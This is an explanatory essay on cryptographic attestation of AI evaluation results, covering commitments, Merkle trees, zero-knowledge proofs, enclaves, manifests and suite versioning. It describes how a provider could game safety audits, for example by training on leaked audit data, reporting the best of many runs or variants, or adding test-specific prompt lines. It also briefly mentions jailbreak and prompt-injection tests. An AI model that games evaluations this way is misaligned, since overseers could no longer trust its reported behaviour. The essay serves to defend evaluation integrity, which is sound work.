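# Verifiable attestation of AI model behaviour and the limits of committed evaluation suites

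## What an attestation of model behaviour is

An attestation of model behaviour is a signed or proved statement, checkable by others, that a particular AI model produced particular results on particular tests. Such statements are needed because hardly anyone outside the companies behind the leading AI models can check the test scores, including safety scores, that those companies publish. The companies mostly keep the weights, the billions of numbers that determine how a model responds, on their own servers and sell access to the answers. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes how outsiders have to take the scores at face value, even though a dishonest provider could invent the outputs behind them. Repeating the tests through a public interface is expensive, and some models, such as those that screen job applications,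 have no public interface.

*Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems while they run, reports that none of the three commercial testing vendors it covers, including Amazon and Google, cryptographically signs evaluation results. Customers get a report but cannot show a third party that nobody has edited it.

Suppose a provider announces that its model refused all 2,000 harmful requests in a test suite. The provider holds the model and wants people to believe the claim. An auditor chooses or checks the requests and the rule for what counts as a refusal. A relying party, such as a regulator or a hospital that wants the model to answer patients' questions, acts on the claim. One organisation can fill two of these roles, but a provider that audits itself has an interest in the outcome.

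Computer security has a vocabulary for exchanges like this. *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, illustrates it with a passport. A citizen shows a birth certificate to the passport agency, the agency issues a passport, and the border officer looks only at the passport. In the hospital's case, the provider is the citizen, the auditor is the agency and the hospital is the border desk. *RFC 9334* also distinguishes trustworthiness, a quality of the other system, from trust, a choice one makes about that system. An attestation supplies evidence of trustworthiness, but the hospital still has to decide whether to trust the system.

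### Four things to believe

Before the hospital can rely on "2,000 out of 2,000", it has to believe four separate things:

1. Someone ran these tests on this model.
2. The published result follows correctly from the model's answers.
3. The model that took the tests is the model now serving the hospital.
4. The result says something about requests that nobody tested.

A provider could report results that don't come from the attested model, by running the suite on a different, more cautious model or on none. It could also count 1,940 refusals and report 2,000. A "correct" count here is only one that follows the declared scoring rule. If the rule treats blank replies or time-outs as refusals, the count will wrongly include them even if its proof is flawless.

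A separate problem is that the hospital may not get the tested model, even from an honest provider. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, split any safety claim into two assertions: that some configuration passed the evaluation, and that people who use the same model name later will reach that configuration. A configuration includes the weights, the provider's standing instructions to the model, the safety filters and the serving software, and providers change all of these without changing the name. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o markedly more agreeable, and OpenAI reversed it within four days. The name stayed the same, so researchers who had tested the model a week earlier could not tell whether their findings still held. Ristea and Mavroudis also collected 69,600 observations of the configuration label that OpenAI attaches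 to its answers, across six model names over two months. None of the names led to a stable configuration, including the dated versions that customers choose because they expect no changes.

Inferring from test results how a model will handle untested requests is a different kind of step. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, built a model that scored over 99% on the data an auditor used and under 30% on fresh samples from the same source. The cryptography worked as designed, but the cheating provider had seen the audit data in advance and doctored the training data to suit it.

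Cryptography can therefore address the run, the count and, with continued checking, the identity of the served model. It cannot establish how the model will behave on the 2,001st request, which has to be inferred from the first 2,000 using assumptions that may be wrong. South and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own method, writing that a verifiable attestation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself".

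### The tools

A hash function turns data of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns "hello" into a 64-character string that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3. Anyone can repeat the calculation, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same hash. A hash can therefore serve as a fingerprint for a weights file of several hundred gigabytes, because changing even one number in the file changes the hash.

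A hash hides its input poorly when the input is easy to guess. If an auditor publishes the hash of one test request, the provider can hash a million likely requests and look for a match. To prevent this, the auditor can use a commitment, in which she joins a long random string to the request and publishes the hash of the two together. Later she opens the commitment by revealing both parts, and anyone can recompute the hash to check them. Luck and colleagues require a commitment to be hiding and binding. Hiding means that the published value leaks nothing about the content, which protects the auditor against a provider who would train on the tests. Binding means that nobody can feasibly open the same value to two different contents, which protects the provider against an auditor who would swap the tests afterwards. A provider can commit to its weights in the same way.

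One commitment to all 2,000 requests has a drawback, because opening it reveals everything. A Merkle tree, which arranges hashes in a binary tree, allows the auditor to reveal one request at a time. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *RFC 9162*, give an example with seven entries. The auditor hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until one value remains, the root, which she publishes. To show that the fourth entry belongs to the tree, she hands over that entry and three hashes: its neighbour's, the one that covers the first two entries, and the one that covers the last three. The checker combines these in order and compares the outcome with the published root. The number of hashes needed grows very slowly with the number of entries, so for a suite of 2,000 requests eleven are enough. (Each entry needs its own random string, or a curious checker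 could guess at the neighbour.)

A digital signature ties a message to the holder of a key. The auditor keeps one key private and publishes a matching one. The auditor uses the private key to compute a short string from the test record, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the string belongs to that auditor and to exactly that record. If somebody changes a figure in the record from 1,940 to 2,000, the check fails. A valid signature identifies who signed a record but is not evidence that the record is true.

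The choice of signature scheme matters for attestations because people may need to check one years after the auditor signed it. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but said that the US post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers, are unaffected. The National Security Agency's current list for national security systems specifies SHA-384 or SHA-512 for hashing and a post-quantum scheme called ML-DSA-87 for general signatures (Stern, 2026). MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that the agency also wants priority for the signing keys inside hardware, which may be impossible to replace after purchase. Some kinds of attestation depend entirely on a key inside a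 chip.

A signed record can still disappear, so it can be kept in a transparency log, a public record where anyone can see additions and nobody can remove an entry unnoticed. Laurie and colleagues designed theirs for the certificates that identify websites, but they note that it works for any kind of data. The log is itself a Merkle tree. When it grows from four entries to seven, the operator publishes a new root and a single hash that covers the three new entries. Anyone who kept the old root can combine it with that hash, and if the result matches the new root, the first four entries are intact. This check does not reveal whether the operator is showing one version of the log to the hospital and another to the regulator. Laurie and colleagues leave that problem outside their design and conclude that users must treat each log as a trusted third party.

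None of this shows that a test took place. There are two main tools for showing that, and the first is the zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a checker that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. In a standard illustration, Ann wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that two balls differ. One is red and one is green, but they are otherwise identical. Ben puts them behind his back, swaps them or leaves them as they are, and brings them out again. Ann then tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls differ, she is right every time, a property called completeness. If they are the same, she can only guess, and her chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is 1 in 2²⁰, about one in a million. A false claim is therefore very unlikely to convince Ben, a property called soundness. The proof is zero-knowledge because Ben is convinced without learning which ball is red.

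In the example, the provider's secret is the weights. The public statement is that a model with the committed weights, given the committed requests and scored by the declared rule, yields 2,000 refusals. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of proof verifiable testing and distinguishes it from verifiable inference, in which the provider proves that a single answer to a customer came from the specified model. In both cases, checking a proof usually takes far less computation than producing it, and the computation needed to produce one is the main obstacle to using these proofs with large language models.

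The other tool is the enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of a computer that even the machine's operator cannot look into. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) explain how enclaves work in *Double Blind Evals*, and report using one to test a proprietary Google model on private prompts. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that authenticate the matching public keys. As the enclave starts up, the machine hashes each layer of software before running it. The chip then signs the list of hashes together with a nonce, a fresh number supplied by the checker, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. The checker compares the hashes with those of the software she expects. Security engineers call this remote attestation. It is evidence of which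 software a machine is running, and it helps to establish a model's behaviour only if that software is the test itself.

The security of a zero-knowledge proof depends on mathematical assumptions. An enclave needs much less computation, but its user must trust that the chip's secrets have not leaked and that the manufacturer and the computer's operator are not colluding.

### A five-line record

With these tools the provider's announcement can shrink to a record of five lines. The values below are invented.

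| Line | Entry | Tool | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 7be1…, covering weights and settings | Hash or commitment | Fixes which model the claim is about |
| Suite | c40a…, covering 2,000 requests and the scoring code | Commitment, Merkle tree | Fixes the tests and lets the auditor reveal them singly |
| Result | 2,000 of 2,000 refused | None | States the claim |
| Run | A proof, or an enclave's report with a nonce | Zero-knowledge proof or enclave | Ties the result to that model and that suite |
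| Publication | Auditor's signature, log entry 48,213, date | Signature, transparency log | Shows who vouches for the record and keeps it from vanishing |

The line for the run is the most important part of the record. Without it, the reported result is an unverified claim, because anyone can hash a real model and a real suite and then write any number underneath.

A real record needs more detail, and its manifest is the full list of what it commits to. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a design for a public agency that uses AI to assess grant applications. The processor signs a single value that covers the running code, the weights, the scoring rubric, the prompt template and the security settings, along with a nonce and the time. An outside verifier compares this value with a reference manifest that the agency has already signed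 and placed in a transparency log. The log prevents the agency from later redefining the correct configuration unnoticed.

*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) reports a small experiment that tried such checks on a security chip's signed reports. The checks rejected an old report when it was tested against a new nonce, and a forged outcome when it was compared with a genuine report. They also flagged a changed model fingerprint, although the experimenters altered a stand-in value and did not re-measure an actual model. According to the paper, the signature shows only that this outcome belongs to this measured state of the machine. The model may still give a different output on another run, because parallel processors can add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different totals. An outsider who repeats the test might therefore see the model answer a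 request that it refused during the attested run.

The record only gives the hospital a reference to compare with the model now in service. South and colleagues propose that the provider answer the hospital's own question and include a proof that refers to the same weights hash as the record. The five lines don't cover requests outside the suite, and adding a sixth line of the same kind would not change that.

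### Benchmarks, audits and certificates

A benchmark is a set of tests and a scoring rule that people use to compare models. The 2,000 requests could serve as one. An attestation is evidence of where a benchmark score came from, and it can accompany any score, high or low.

An audit involves judgement. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), for example, covers outside assessment of whole companies' safety and security practices, and distinguishes several levels of assurance. An auditor doing such an assessment can ask whether the 2,000 requests were the right ones to test, or whether managers overruled a worried tester. A proof that a program ran correctly can't answer those questions. An attestation can still be useful evidence in an audit, because the auditor need not take the provider's word for the test results.

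Certification is a body's decision that a model meets a requirement, often followed by permission to sell or deploy it. Cryptographers also use the word more narrowly. Luck and colleagues use "cryptographic model certification" to mean a protocol that ends in a pass or a fail, after which the auditor may sign the commitment to the model. A hospital told that a model is "certified" will probably take this as a statement about how the model behaves with patients, but most of these protocols cover only a fixed set of audit data. Luck and colleagues examined nine published schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable to a provider who prepares a model to pass.

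## Recording which system and which test version the attestation covers

The record in the hospital example begins with two hashes, one covering the model and its settings and one covering the suite. If either hash changes, the hospital can tell that something is different but not what. The manifest behind the hashes has a separate entry for each thing that could alter the result. For the refusal test, it might contain these twelve entries (the values are invented).

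| Field | Entry | What could change unnoticed without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Merkle root over the model's layers | The provider could train the model further and keep its name |
| Number format | 16-bit | The provider could store each weight in 4 bits to save memory, and the rounding could tip borderline refusals |
| Tokenizer, which splits text into numbered pieces | Hash of the tokenizer files | The same drug name could reach the model as different numbers and get a different response |
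| System prompt, the provider's standing instructions | Hash of the full text | A line that tells the model to refuse anything doubtful could be there for the test and gone afterwards |
| Tools | None | With web search, the model could find and repeat instructions that it would not have written itself |
| Sampling settings, which control how randomly the model picks each word | Temperature 0 | At a higher temperature the model sometimes picks less likely words, including the opening words of an answer it normally refuses to give |
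| Reasoning budget | High | With less room to reason, the model could miss the purpose of a disguised request |
| Safety filters, separate programs that block requests or answers | Off | Blocks by a filter could pass for refusals by the model |
| Prompts | Merkle root over the 2,000 requests | Someone could swap the hardest requests for easier ones |
| Scoring code | Hash of the program | Someone could start to count time-outs as refusals |
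| Judge model, a second model that decides what counts as a refusal | Dated version and instructions | A lenient judge could accept answers that refuse in the first line and then comply |
| Number of attempts | One per request, first run counts | The provider could run the suite ten times and report the best run |

If the provider wants to keep an entry secret, such as its system prompt, it can publish a commitment to the text instead. The hospital can then detect any later change to the prompt but can't read it. Someone who has read the prompt, normally the auditor, has to confirm that it contains nothing written specially for the test.

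The more times a provider runs a test, the more likely it is to get a perfect score by chance. Suppose a model complies with one harmful request in a thousand, at random. It has about a 14% chance of refusing all 2,000 requests in one run, but a provider that makes ten runs and reports the best has a 77% chance of reporting a perfect score. Testers can also use repeated attempts to make a test harder to pass. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, in which the model succeeds only if it resists every attempt by the attacker.

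OpenAI runs its main refusal tests on the model without the product's safeguards, but it tested the protections for users under 18 with those protections switched on. Either choice can be sensible, since testing without safeguards measures the model and testing with them measures the product that the hospital would buy.

Twelve entries are not always enough, and the manifest should also include the type of account. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that its refusals can become stricter for users whom the company flags as potentially high-risk. An auditor who sends 2,000 harmful requests from one account looks a lot like such a user, and could see more refusals than a nurse would. Special access can instead make a model refuse less. Some of OpenAI's published cybersecurity results for Astra come from an access tier called Daybreak Blue, not the default configuration.

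The attestation should also include any fallback model, which answers when the main model does not. In November 2026 OpenAI compared its GPT-6.2 Astra with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), Astra's score covered all 122 tasks but Fable's covered only 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine tasks that used a fallback model. The two models also ran at different reasoning settings, "xhigh" for Astra and the maximum for Fable. A reader who saw only the two percentages would assume that both models had been tested under the same conditions.

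### Behaviour changes with fixed weights

A hash of the weights is the most obvious entry, but it would have missed several changes in behaviour that Anthropic has documented. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, got worse in spring 2026 although the weights had not changed. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. One, on March 4, lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long reasoning had made the screen appear frozen. Anthropic reversed it on April 7 after users complained. Another, on April 16, added a line to the system prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final responses to 100. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem with the new prompt.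 Anthropic then removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. It withdrew the line on April 20.

Entries for the reasoning budget and the system prompt would expose both changes. None of the twelve entries would expose a bug that Anthropic introduced on March 26. The company meant to delete the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a conversation after more than an hour. Instead, the software deleted it at every later turn, so the model had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. A manifest needs an entry for the version of the conversation management software to expose this bug. Rerunning the refusal suite would not have revealed it if each of the 2,000 requests opened a new conversation.

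Faults in the machines that serve a model can have similar effects. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs from August and September 2025. One bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. This happened to 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers. A user who reached the wrong server was likely to stay there for follow-up messages, so an auditor and a hospital could have consistently got different results from the same model on the same day. The share of misrouted requests also varied by platform, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's and staying below 0.0004% on Google's.

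Another bug occasionally gave a high probability to text that had no place in the answer, such as Thai characters in a reply to an English question. The remaining bug came from mismatched number formats. The model computed the probabilities of possible next words in 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, the program that translates code for the chip, carried out some steps in 32-bit numbers for speed. The steps could then give different results for which word was most probable, and that word was sometimes dropped altogether. Anthropic's fix exposed a deeper fault in a shortcut for finding the most probable words. The shortcut sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests that a chip handles together), so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

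A manifest is a weak defence against faults like these, because it lists what the provider intends to run. In the worst hour, a manifest that named the correct servers would have been wrong for about one in six Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic's own tests also missed the problem, partly because the model often recovers from isolated mistakes. Neither of Anthropic's accounts gives refusal rates, so a score like the hospital's might not have changed. Even so, Anthropic had accidentally changed its model's behaviour and needed weeks to find out how.

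### New versions of a test suite

Suites also change, usually for good reasons. OpenAI published its system card for GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. On September 22 it revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers about health, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. That day it also added Astra's results on updated versions of some of its alignment tests. OpenAI also retired two tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Recent models score so close to the maximum on these tests that the results no longer distinguish between them. A suite on which a model refuses all 2,000 requests has the same weakness, since no later model can do better.

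A new answer key can change a score even when the model's answers stay the same. Suppose 30 of the 2,000 requests ask for the lethal dose of a common drug, and the model refuses all 30. The auditor first marks refusal as correct, then learns that clinicians need this information and changes the key to mark refusal as wrong. The score falls from 2,000 to 1,970.

A new judge can have a larger effect. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, tested how well several models follow written rules taken from financial regulations, AI companies' specifications and similar documents. One model judged all the responses, then two others judged the same stored responses. The ranking of the tested models stayed the same, but one model's score varied by as much as 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. The hospital's claim is about a level, not a ranking, so a change of judge could affect whether it holds.

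Rhodes and Singer also cut each response to a fixed length before the judge reads it. With such a rule, a judge could miss compliance at the end of a long response that began with a refusal. The cut-off is part of the scoring code, and so is any rule for cleaning the test data. Uddin, Orpita and colleagues (2026), in *ZK-SR117*, measured the gap in a mortgage model's approval rates between white and nonwhite applicants. One row of their data contained an absurd loan-to-value ratio, probably a placeholder code, which distorted both the trained model and the test. After they added a rule that clipped extreme values, the gap fell from 9.1 to 6.5 percentage points.

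Sometimes the auditor has to replace the tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned about contamination, meaning that the model might have been trained on the test material, and built a new set from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. When an auditor retires a suite, she should stop issuing attestations on it but keep its commitment and records so that people can still check earlier attestations. For any smaller edit, she should publish a new version number, a new commitment and a list of the requests she added, removed, reworded or relabelled.

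### Comparing scores from different versions

OpenAI warns that scores in its earlier system cards are generally not directly comparable with those in the latest ones, because its policies, graders and datasets change. Whether anyone can restore a comparison depends on what changed and what was kept.

If only the judge, the scoring code or the answer key has changed, the auditor can rescore the old model's stored responses with the new version. Rhodes and Singer designed their suite so that they can apply a new judge without running the tested model again. Each record contains the judge's full prompt, the raw output, the judge's exact version and the test set's version. The auditor should commit to the stored responses at the time of the test, or someone could edit them before they are rescored. If she has only removed some requests, she can recalculate both scores over the ones that remain.

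The old model has to run again when the suite contains new or reworded requests, though only on those requests if they don't depend on one another. It has to repeat the whole suite when the system prompt, the tools, the reasoning budget or the number of attempts is different. It also has to repeat the suite when the auditor has replaced an automated attacker that adapts to the model's replies, because the new attacker would have sent different messages.

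A rerun requires the old configuration, which may no longer exist. OpenAI cautions that its comparison figures for previously launched models may come from later versions of those models. A provider that has kept everything listed in the old manifest can restore the system that was originally tested. If the provider cannot restore that system, the auditor can publish both scores but should not report the difference between them.

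Even a proper rerun can favour the newer model. OpenAI drew its fixed set of jailbreak prompts from attacks designed to break its earlier models, and says it therefore expects those models to have lower refusal rates. A suite assembled from one model's failures will make that model look worse than its successor even if the two are equally safe on average. An auditor can reduce this bias by including requests she chose without looking at either model's failures.

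### Expiry and renewal

An attestation of a past run remains true after the model changes, but there is no longer a reason to apply it to the model now in service. The auditor should therefore leave the old record in the transparency log and add a dated entry that marks it as superseded, or as withdrawn if the test was faulty.

Fine-tuning, or further training on new data, changes the weights and should end the attestation immediately. Uddin and colleagues checked that zero-knowledge proofs enforce this. They trained two versions of their mortgage model, Model A and Model B, on different portions of the same data, as if a bank had retrained it between inspections. Each version had its own verifying key, a public value for checking proofs. Each proof passed with its own version's key, but the software rejected Model A's proof when they checked it with Model B's key. Both models were logistic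 regressions with four inputs, tiny compared with a language model. The implementation also lacks a separate commitment to the weights, so an examiner can confirm that a proof matches the key she holds but cannot independently connect that key to weights the bank discloses.

A new system prompt doesn't change the weights hash, but it comes before every request, so the provider should rerun the whole suite. After the Claude Code complaints, Anthropic promised to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to that product's system prompt. The provider should also rerun the whole suite after changes to the tools, the filters, the reasoning budget or the number format.

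An attestation can remain valid after the auditor releases a new version of the suite. If she still considers the old tests sound, she can set a date, perhaps 90 days ahead, after which only attestations made on the new version count. If she changed the suite because the answer key was wrong or the provider had seen the tests, the old attestation should end immediately.

An attestation should also expire on a fixed date, even if no entry has changed. Uddin and colleagues tie each attestation to a period of supervision and to data issued within that period, so that a bank cannot reuse an old, favourable result. A fixed expiry date also limits the harm from changes that the manifest doesn't cover.

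If every release cancelled the attestation, the hospital would rarely hold a valid one, and a provider might put off an urgent repair to a safety filter. In April 2026, for example, Claude Code went from version 2.1.101 to version 2.1.116 in ten days. If the provider could decide which changes are minor, it would have an interest in the answer, and it could also make an honest mistake, as Anthropic did about the word limits. A compromise would let the provider deploy a change straight away as long as it logs the new manifest the same day and reruns the suite within, say, a week. Until then the log would list the model as "changed, not yet retested", and the hospital could decide whether to keep using it.

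### Existing record formats

Several formats already cover parts of the manifest. The simplest is model signing, in which a publisher signs a model's files and anyone who downloads them can check the signature. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* (2025) reports that since March 2025 the company has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue, using a specification from the Open Source Security Foundation. The signature verifies the files but not the model's behaviour, and it is of little use to a hospital that sends its questions to a provider's server and never receives the files.

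*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a longer chain of signed records to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body. The chain runs from the training data to the weights, any version with rounded weights, the deployment and each answer. The record for a rounded version includes the largest error in each layer, so a checker can look for suspicious changes. The signature on an answer covers hashes of the request, the answer and the weights. The hospital could use this chain to trace an answer back to a particular set of weights. However, the records have no fields for temperature, reasoning budget or test scores, and Sharif places behavioural verification outside the draft's scope, so a provider could produce a flawless chain for a model that fails every safety test. The draft had an expiry date of 2 October 2026, and Sharif acknowledges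 that its signature scheme is not quantum-resistant.

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence), which came under the governance of the Linux Foundation in August 2026, comes closer to behaviour. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) describes it as a hardware-backed record of an AI agent's activity. It links the environment the agent ran in, the software, the policies in force, the classes of data and the tools it used. OPAQUE, which developed TRACE, argues that a written policy does not prove which controls stayed in force while a system ran. A TRACE record could therefore supply evidence for some entries that a provider would otherwise only declare. But it covers what an agent did on one occasion, and an agent that used only permitted tools may still have given a patient dangerous advice.

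An attestation of test results could borrow a model signature for the weights, Sharif's rounding record for the number format, and TRACE for the tools and policies. The auditor would still have to add the suite version, the judge, the number of attempts and the score.

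## Choosing the tests and committing to them in the right order

The auditor's published commitment to her 2,000 requests proves only that they have not changed since she published it. It would look the same if every request were trivially easy, or if she had emailed the list to the provider a month earlier. The hospital also needs to know whether she chose the requests well, and whether the provider saw them while it could still change the model.

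Only people can judge whether the test requests are well chosen. A paediatrician might notice that none of them mentions a child, but nobody could learn that from a hash of the requests. Cryptography can do more to establish the order of events. If the provider commits to its model before the auditor reveals the requests, and both steps are recorded in a transparency log, anyone can check which came first. The log cannot rule out that someone privately leaked the requests to the provider before it committed.

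### Public, secret and randomly drawn suites

An auditor can publish her suite in advance, keep it secret until the test, or draw it at random from a larger pool once the provider has committed to a model. Each option requires trust in something different.

| Suite | Whom the hospital has to trust | Whom the provider has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Public | The provider, not to have trained on the requests | Nobody, since it can read the requests and object to them beforehand |
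| Secret | The auditor, to have chosen well and leaked nothing | The auditor, to have chosen and labelled the requests fairly |
| Drawn at random | Whoever built the pool, and everyone with access to it | Whoever built the pool, and whoever makes the draw |

A public suite has the advantage that outsiders can criticise it. But a provider can train on it, even by accident, because public test sets get copied around the web and end up in training data.

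A secret suite prevents this for as long as it stays secret, which may be only until its first use, because a provider that runs the model on its own servers receives every request. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors type a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous answers. They point out that companies serving their own models to the site can collect the prompts. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test set of similar prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks.

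With a random draw, the provider can't prepare for the 2,000 requests it will get. It can still prepare for the whole pool if the pool is public and small enough to train on, so the auditor should keep the pool secret or write new requests for each audit. The auditor could also redraw until she got a sample she liked. To prevent this, each side can choose a random number and publish a commitment to it in the log. Once both commitments are there, the two sides reveal their numbers, and the sum determines the draw. Neither side can control the result as long as the other chose at random. If the provider sees the auditor's number and then refuses to reveal its own, the audit should count as failed.

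### Passing an audit with a bad model

Luck and colleagues worked out what a dishonest provider gains by seeing the audit data before committing to a model. In their running example, an auditor wants an accurate model from an insurer that would save money by denying nearly every claim. In a typical scheme, the auditor sends her data, and the insurer then commits to a model and proves its accuracy on that data. Having seen the data, the insurer can forge training data so that the trained model answers correctly on the audit set but denies almost all other claims. Because the insurer follows the declared training procedure exactly, even a proof of correct training would not expose the forgery.

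The attack requires only that the provider know at least part of the audit data before committing to the model. Luck and colleagues tried it on six public datasets, including census, credit and criminal justice records. They used 1,000 records from each as the audit set (500 for the smallest dataset) and held back 30% to stand in for real use. The model that fell from over 99% to under 30% was their most extreme case. When they tried to maximise denials, the denial rate stayed close to that of an honest model on the audit set but approached 100% on fresh data. They also hid discrimination on three datasets, where the gap between men and women in the rate of favourable predictions was near zero during the audit and near its maximum afterwards.

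An auditor may not catch this by comparing the provider's training data with her own. Luck and colleagues ran two standard statistical tests, one for a difference in averages and one for a difference in spread, and the forged data passed both.

Most of these results are for decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions and are easy to steer precisely. The effect on neural networks was smaller. On employment data, the forged networks averaged 88.8% accuracy on the audit set and 69.8% on held-out data. Luck and colleagues did not attack a large language model, but a provider that had the hospital's 2,000 requests would hardly need a sophisticated method, because it could train the model to refuse them.

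Of the nine schemes that Luck and colleagues examined, six are vulnerable. Three of these are vulnerable outright, and the other three are vulnerable when the audit data are public, which their own designers suggest as a use. Two of the remaining schemes keep checking the model while customers use it, so they don't depend on a single audit set. The last, which Kang and colleagues proposed in 2022, puts the steps in the right order. The provider commits to its model, the customer commits to a test set, and both deposit money. The customer reveals the tests only after that, and the provider loses its deposit if it can't prove the accuracy it promised.

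### Committing to the model before seeing the tests

Luck and colleagues argue that security should be defined over the whole population that the audit data came from. A model that has the required property across that population should pass, and one that clearly lacks it should fail, each with only a small, stated probability of error. The word "clearly" is needed because the auditor sees only a sample, so a model close to the pass mark could pass or fail. The definition also requires a binding commitment and a zero-knowledge proof.

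Their repaired protocol has three steps: the provider commits to the model, the auditor draws a fresh random sample, and the provider proves the result on that sample. Suppose the test, on a fresh sample, wrongly fails a good model with probability at most *p* and wrongly passes a bad one with probability at most *q*. They prove that the whole protocol then fails an honest provider's good model with probability at most *p*, and passes a cheating provider's bad model with probability at most about *q*, plus the tiny chance of fooling the proof system. The provider gains nothing by preparing, because the model was already final when the auditor drew the sample.

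For accuracy, Luck and colleagues turn this into numbers. Say the auditor wants an error rate of at most 5%. She draws 10,000 examples and sets the pass mark two points higher, at 7%, to allow for bad luck. A model with a true error rate of 5% or less then passes with probability of at least 99.9%, and a model above 9% gets through with probability of at most 0.1%. In general, with *n* examples and an allowance of δ, both kinds of mistake have probability at most 2·exp(−2*n*δ²). Halving the allowance to one point therefore takes 40,000 examples. With only 2,000, the allowance has to be about 4.4 points, and the auditor could rule out only models with a true error rate above roughly 13.7%. (Tighter bounds exist for suites with few or no failures.)

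The theorem assumes that the auditor samples honestly from the right population, which for the hospital means requests like those its patients will send. It also makes audits more expensive, because each one normally reveals its data, so the next needs a new sample. Luck and colleagues mention that the auditor could avoid this by using further cryptography to keep her data hidden during the test, or by auditing continuously on users' own requests. Their protocol doesn't help with properties that have no audit set, such as whether the provider protected the privacy of the people in its training data.

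Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, apply the same order to language models:

1. **Fix the objective.** The auditor chooses a formula that turns the model's outputs on a set of texts into one number, and a range of values that she will accept. The provider translates the formula and the model's architecture into a fixed list of arithmetic constraints.
2. **Commit the weights.** The provider sends the auditor a commitment to the weights.
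3. **Reveal the tests.** Only now does the auditor choose the texts and send them.
4. **Prove the result.** The provider runs the committed model on the texts and proves that the number it reports is correct. The proof works backwards from the output, one layer of the model at a time, and the auditor checks that the layers link up. She accepts if every check passes and the number falls within her range.

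Because the objective comes first, the provider cannot switch to a formula that makes its model look better after seeing the texts, and the auditor cannot change the range after seeing the result. The auditor needs some basis for choosing the range. Liang and colleagues cite earlier work in which extra training on biomedical text lowered a model's loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99, where loss measures how badly the model predicts the next word. An upper limit of 1.15 would separate the model before the extra training from the model after it, but for a new task the auditor would have to collect her own calibration data.

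Liang and colleagues prove a bound on the chance that an auditor accepts a wrong number. They put it at around 1 in 2¹²⁷ for models with a little over a billion parameters, and the proofs take about a minute for the operations they measured. The theorem covers only the texts that the auditor sent. To draw a conclusion about other texts, she would have to choose her texts at random and add a statistical argument like the one by Luck and colleagues. Liang and colleagues warn against reading a certificate as a broader guarantee of a model's safety.

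The choice of objective also limits what the hospital can learn. For refusals, Liang and colleagues suggest, as one option, measuring the probability that the model assigns to a set of prepared refusals. But a model can assign a high probability to a polite refusal and still comply some of the time when it generates its own answer. The claim "2,000 out of 2,000" is about answers the model generated, so the proof would also have to cover how those answers were generated and judged.

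For a system like the hospital's, the provider should commit to the whole manifest in step 2. If it committed only to the weights, it could read the 2,000 requests and then add a line to the system prompt that deals with them. The provider could also abandon the audit if it disliked the tests, commit to a different model and ask for a new audit. The four steps don't prevent this, so the log has to show abandoned audits too.

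### Selective reporting

Suppose the provider trains ten variants of its model, each of which complies with 1% of harmful requests, and the auditor tests each variant on 200 such requests. Each variant has a 13% chance (0.99²⁰⁰) of refusing all 200. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten does so is 76%. The provider can then publish that variant's clean record without disclosing the other nine.

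Every line of that record is true. The manifest can even truthfully include "one attempt, first run counts", because this variant took the test only once. But the variant still complies with one harmful request in a hundred, so on average it would comply with two of the next 200.

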